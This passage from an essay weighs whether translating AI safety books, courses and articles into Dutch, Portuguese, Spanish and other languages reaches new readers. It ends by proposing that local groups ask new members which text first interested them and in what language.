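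The case for a Dutch edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to make, because nearly everyone in the Netherlands knows some English. The reader who questioned the need for it also suggested, without much confidence, that educated Dutch people might prefer to read technical non-fiction in the original, while another suspected that many would rather read in Dutch. Both could be right about different people. A computer science student may well choose the English edition, while the student's parents choose the Dutch one or neither. Sales of the two editions in Dutch bookshops would show how many readers prefer each, but those figures don't seem to be public.

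A better argument for English is that people still need it for many later courses, research programmes and jobs. A Brazilian who reads only Portuguese can now take BlueDot's alignment course in translation but would struggle to apply for a job afterwards. If an organisation mainly wants more researchers, translations can do little for people who won't learn English, and people who already know it might gain more from a better English course. The number of readers who change jobs is also an imperfect measure of a translation, because it depends partly on how well they know English.

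However, most readers will never work in AI safety, and translations can be useful to them and to people who do know English. The same Brazilian found that the Portuguese articles had helped members connect with one another, even if the articles weren't the first thing those members had read. View counts don't show this benefit well. An organiser who gives an article to 12 people before a meeting adds only 12 views, but the whole group can then discuss it in their own language.

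Translated books can also attract people who could read the original. The Brazilian gave the example of Steven Pinker and Yuval Noah Harari. Most of this person's acquaintances could read their books in English but first heard of them because of a recent translation. A local publisher sends out review copies and arranges interviews, and people then want to read what their friends are talking about. The Brazilian therefore recommended short, attractive texts for reaching the general public online and books for reaching journalists and policymakers. This theory draws on experience in one country, but it fits what happened in China, where most people learned about *AI 2027* through someone else's account of it.

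People who never search in English are the most obvious audience for translations, but there is the least evidence about them. Before the book by Yudkowsky and Soares came out, a reader from Spain urged MIRI to have it translated, arguing that EU institutions were discussing AI risk but ordinary people in Spain were not, and that politicians would do little unless voters cared. The Spanish edition has since been published. Its sales alone would not show whether it led more people in Spain to discuss AI risk, because a few thousand readers could include several journalists with large audiences, or none. Polls in Spain before and after the book's publicity might show a change in awareness, though the book's effect would be difficult to separate from that of other AI news.

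Local groups could collect better evidence with almost no effort by asking each new member which text or video first interested them, what language it was in, and whether they would have read or watched it in English. After a year, even a group with 50 new members would have a better answer to the Brazilian's question than any view count now provides.
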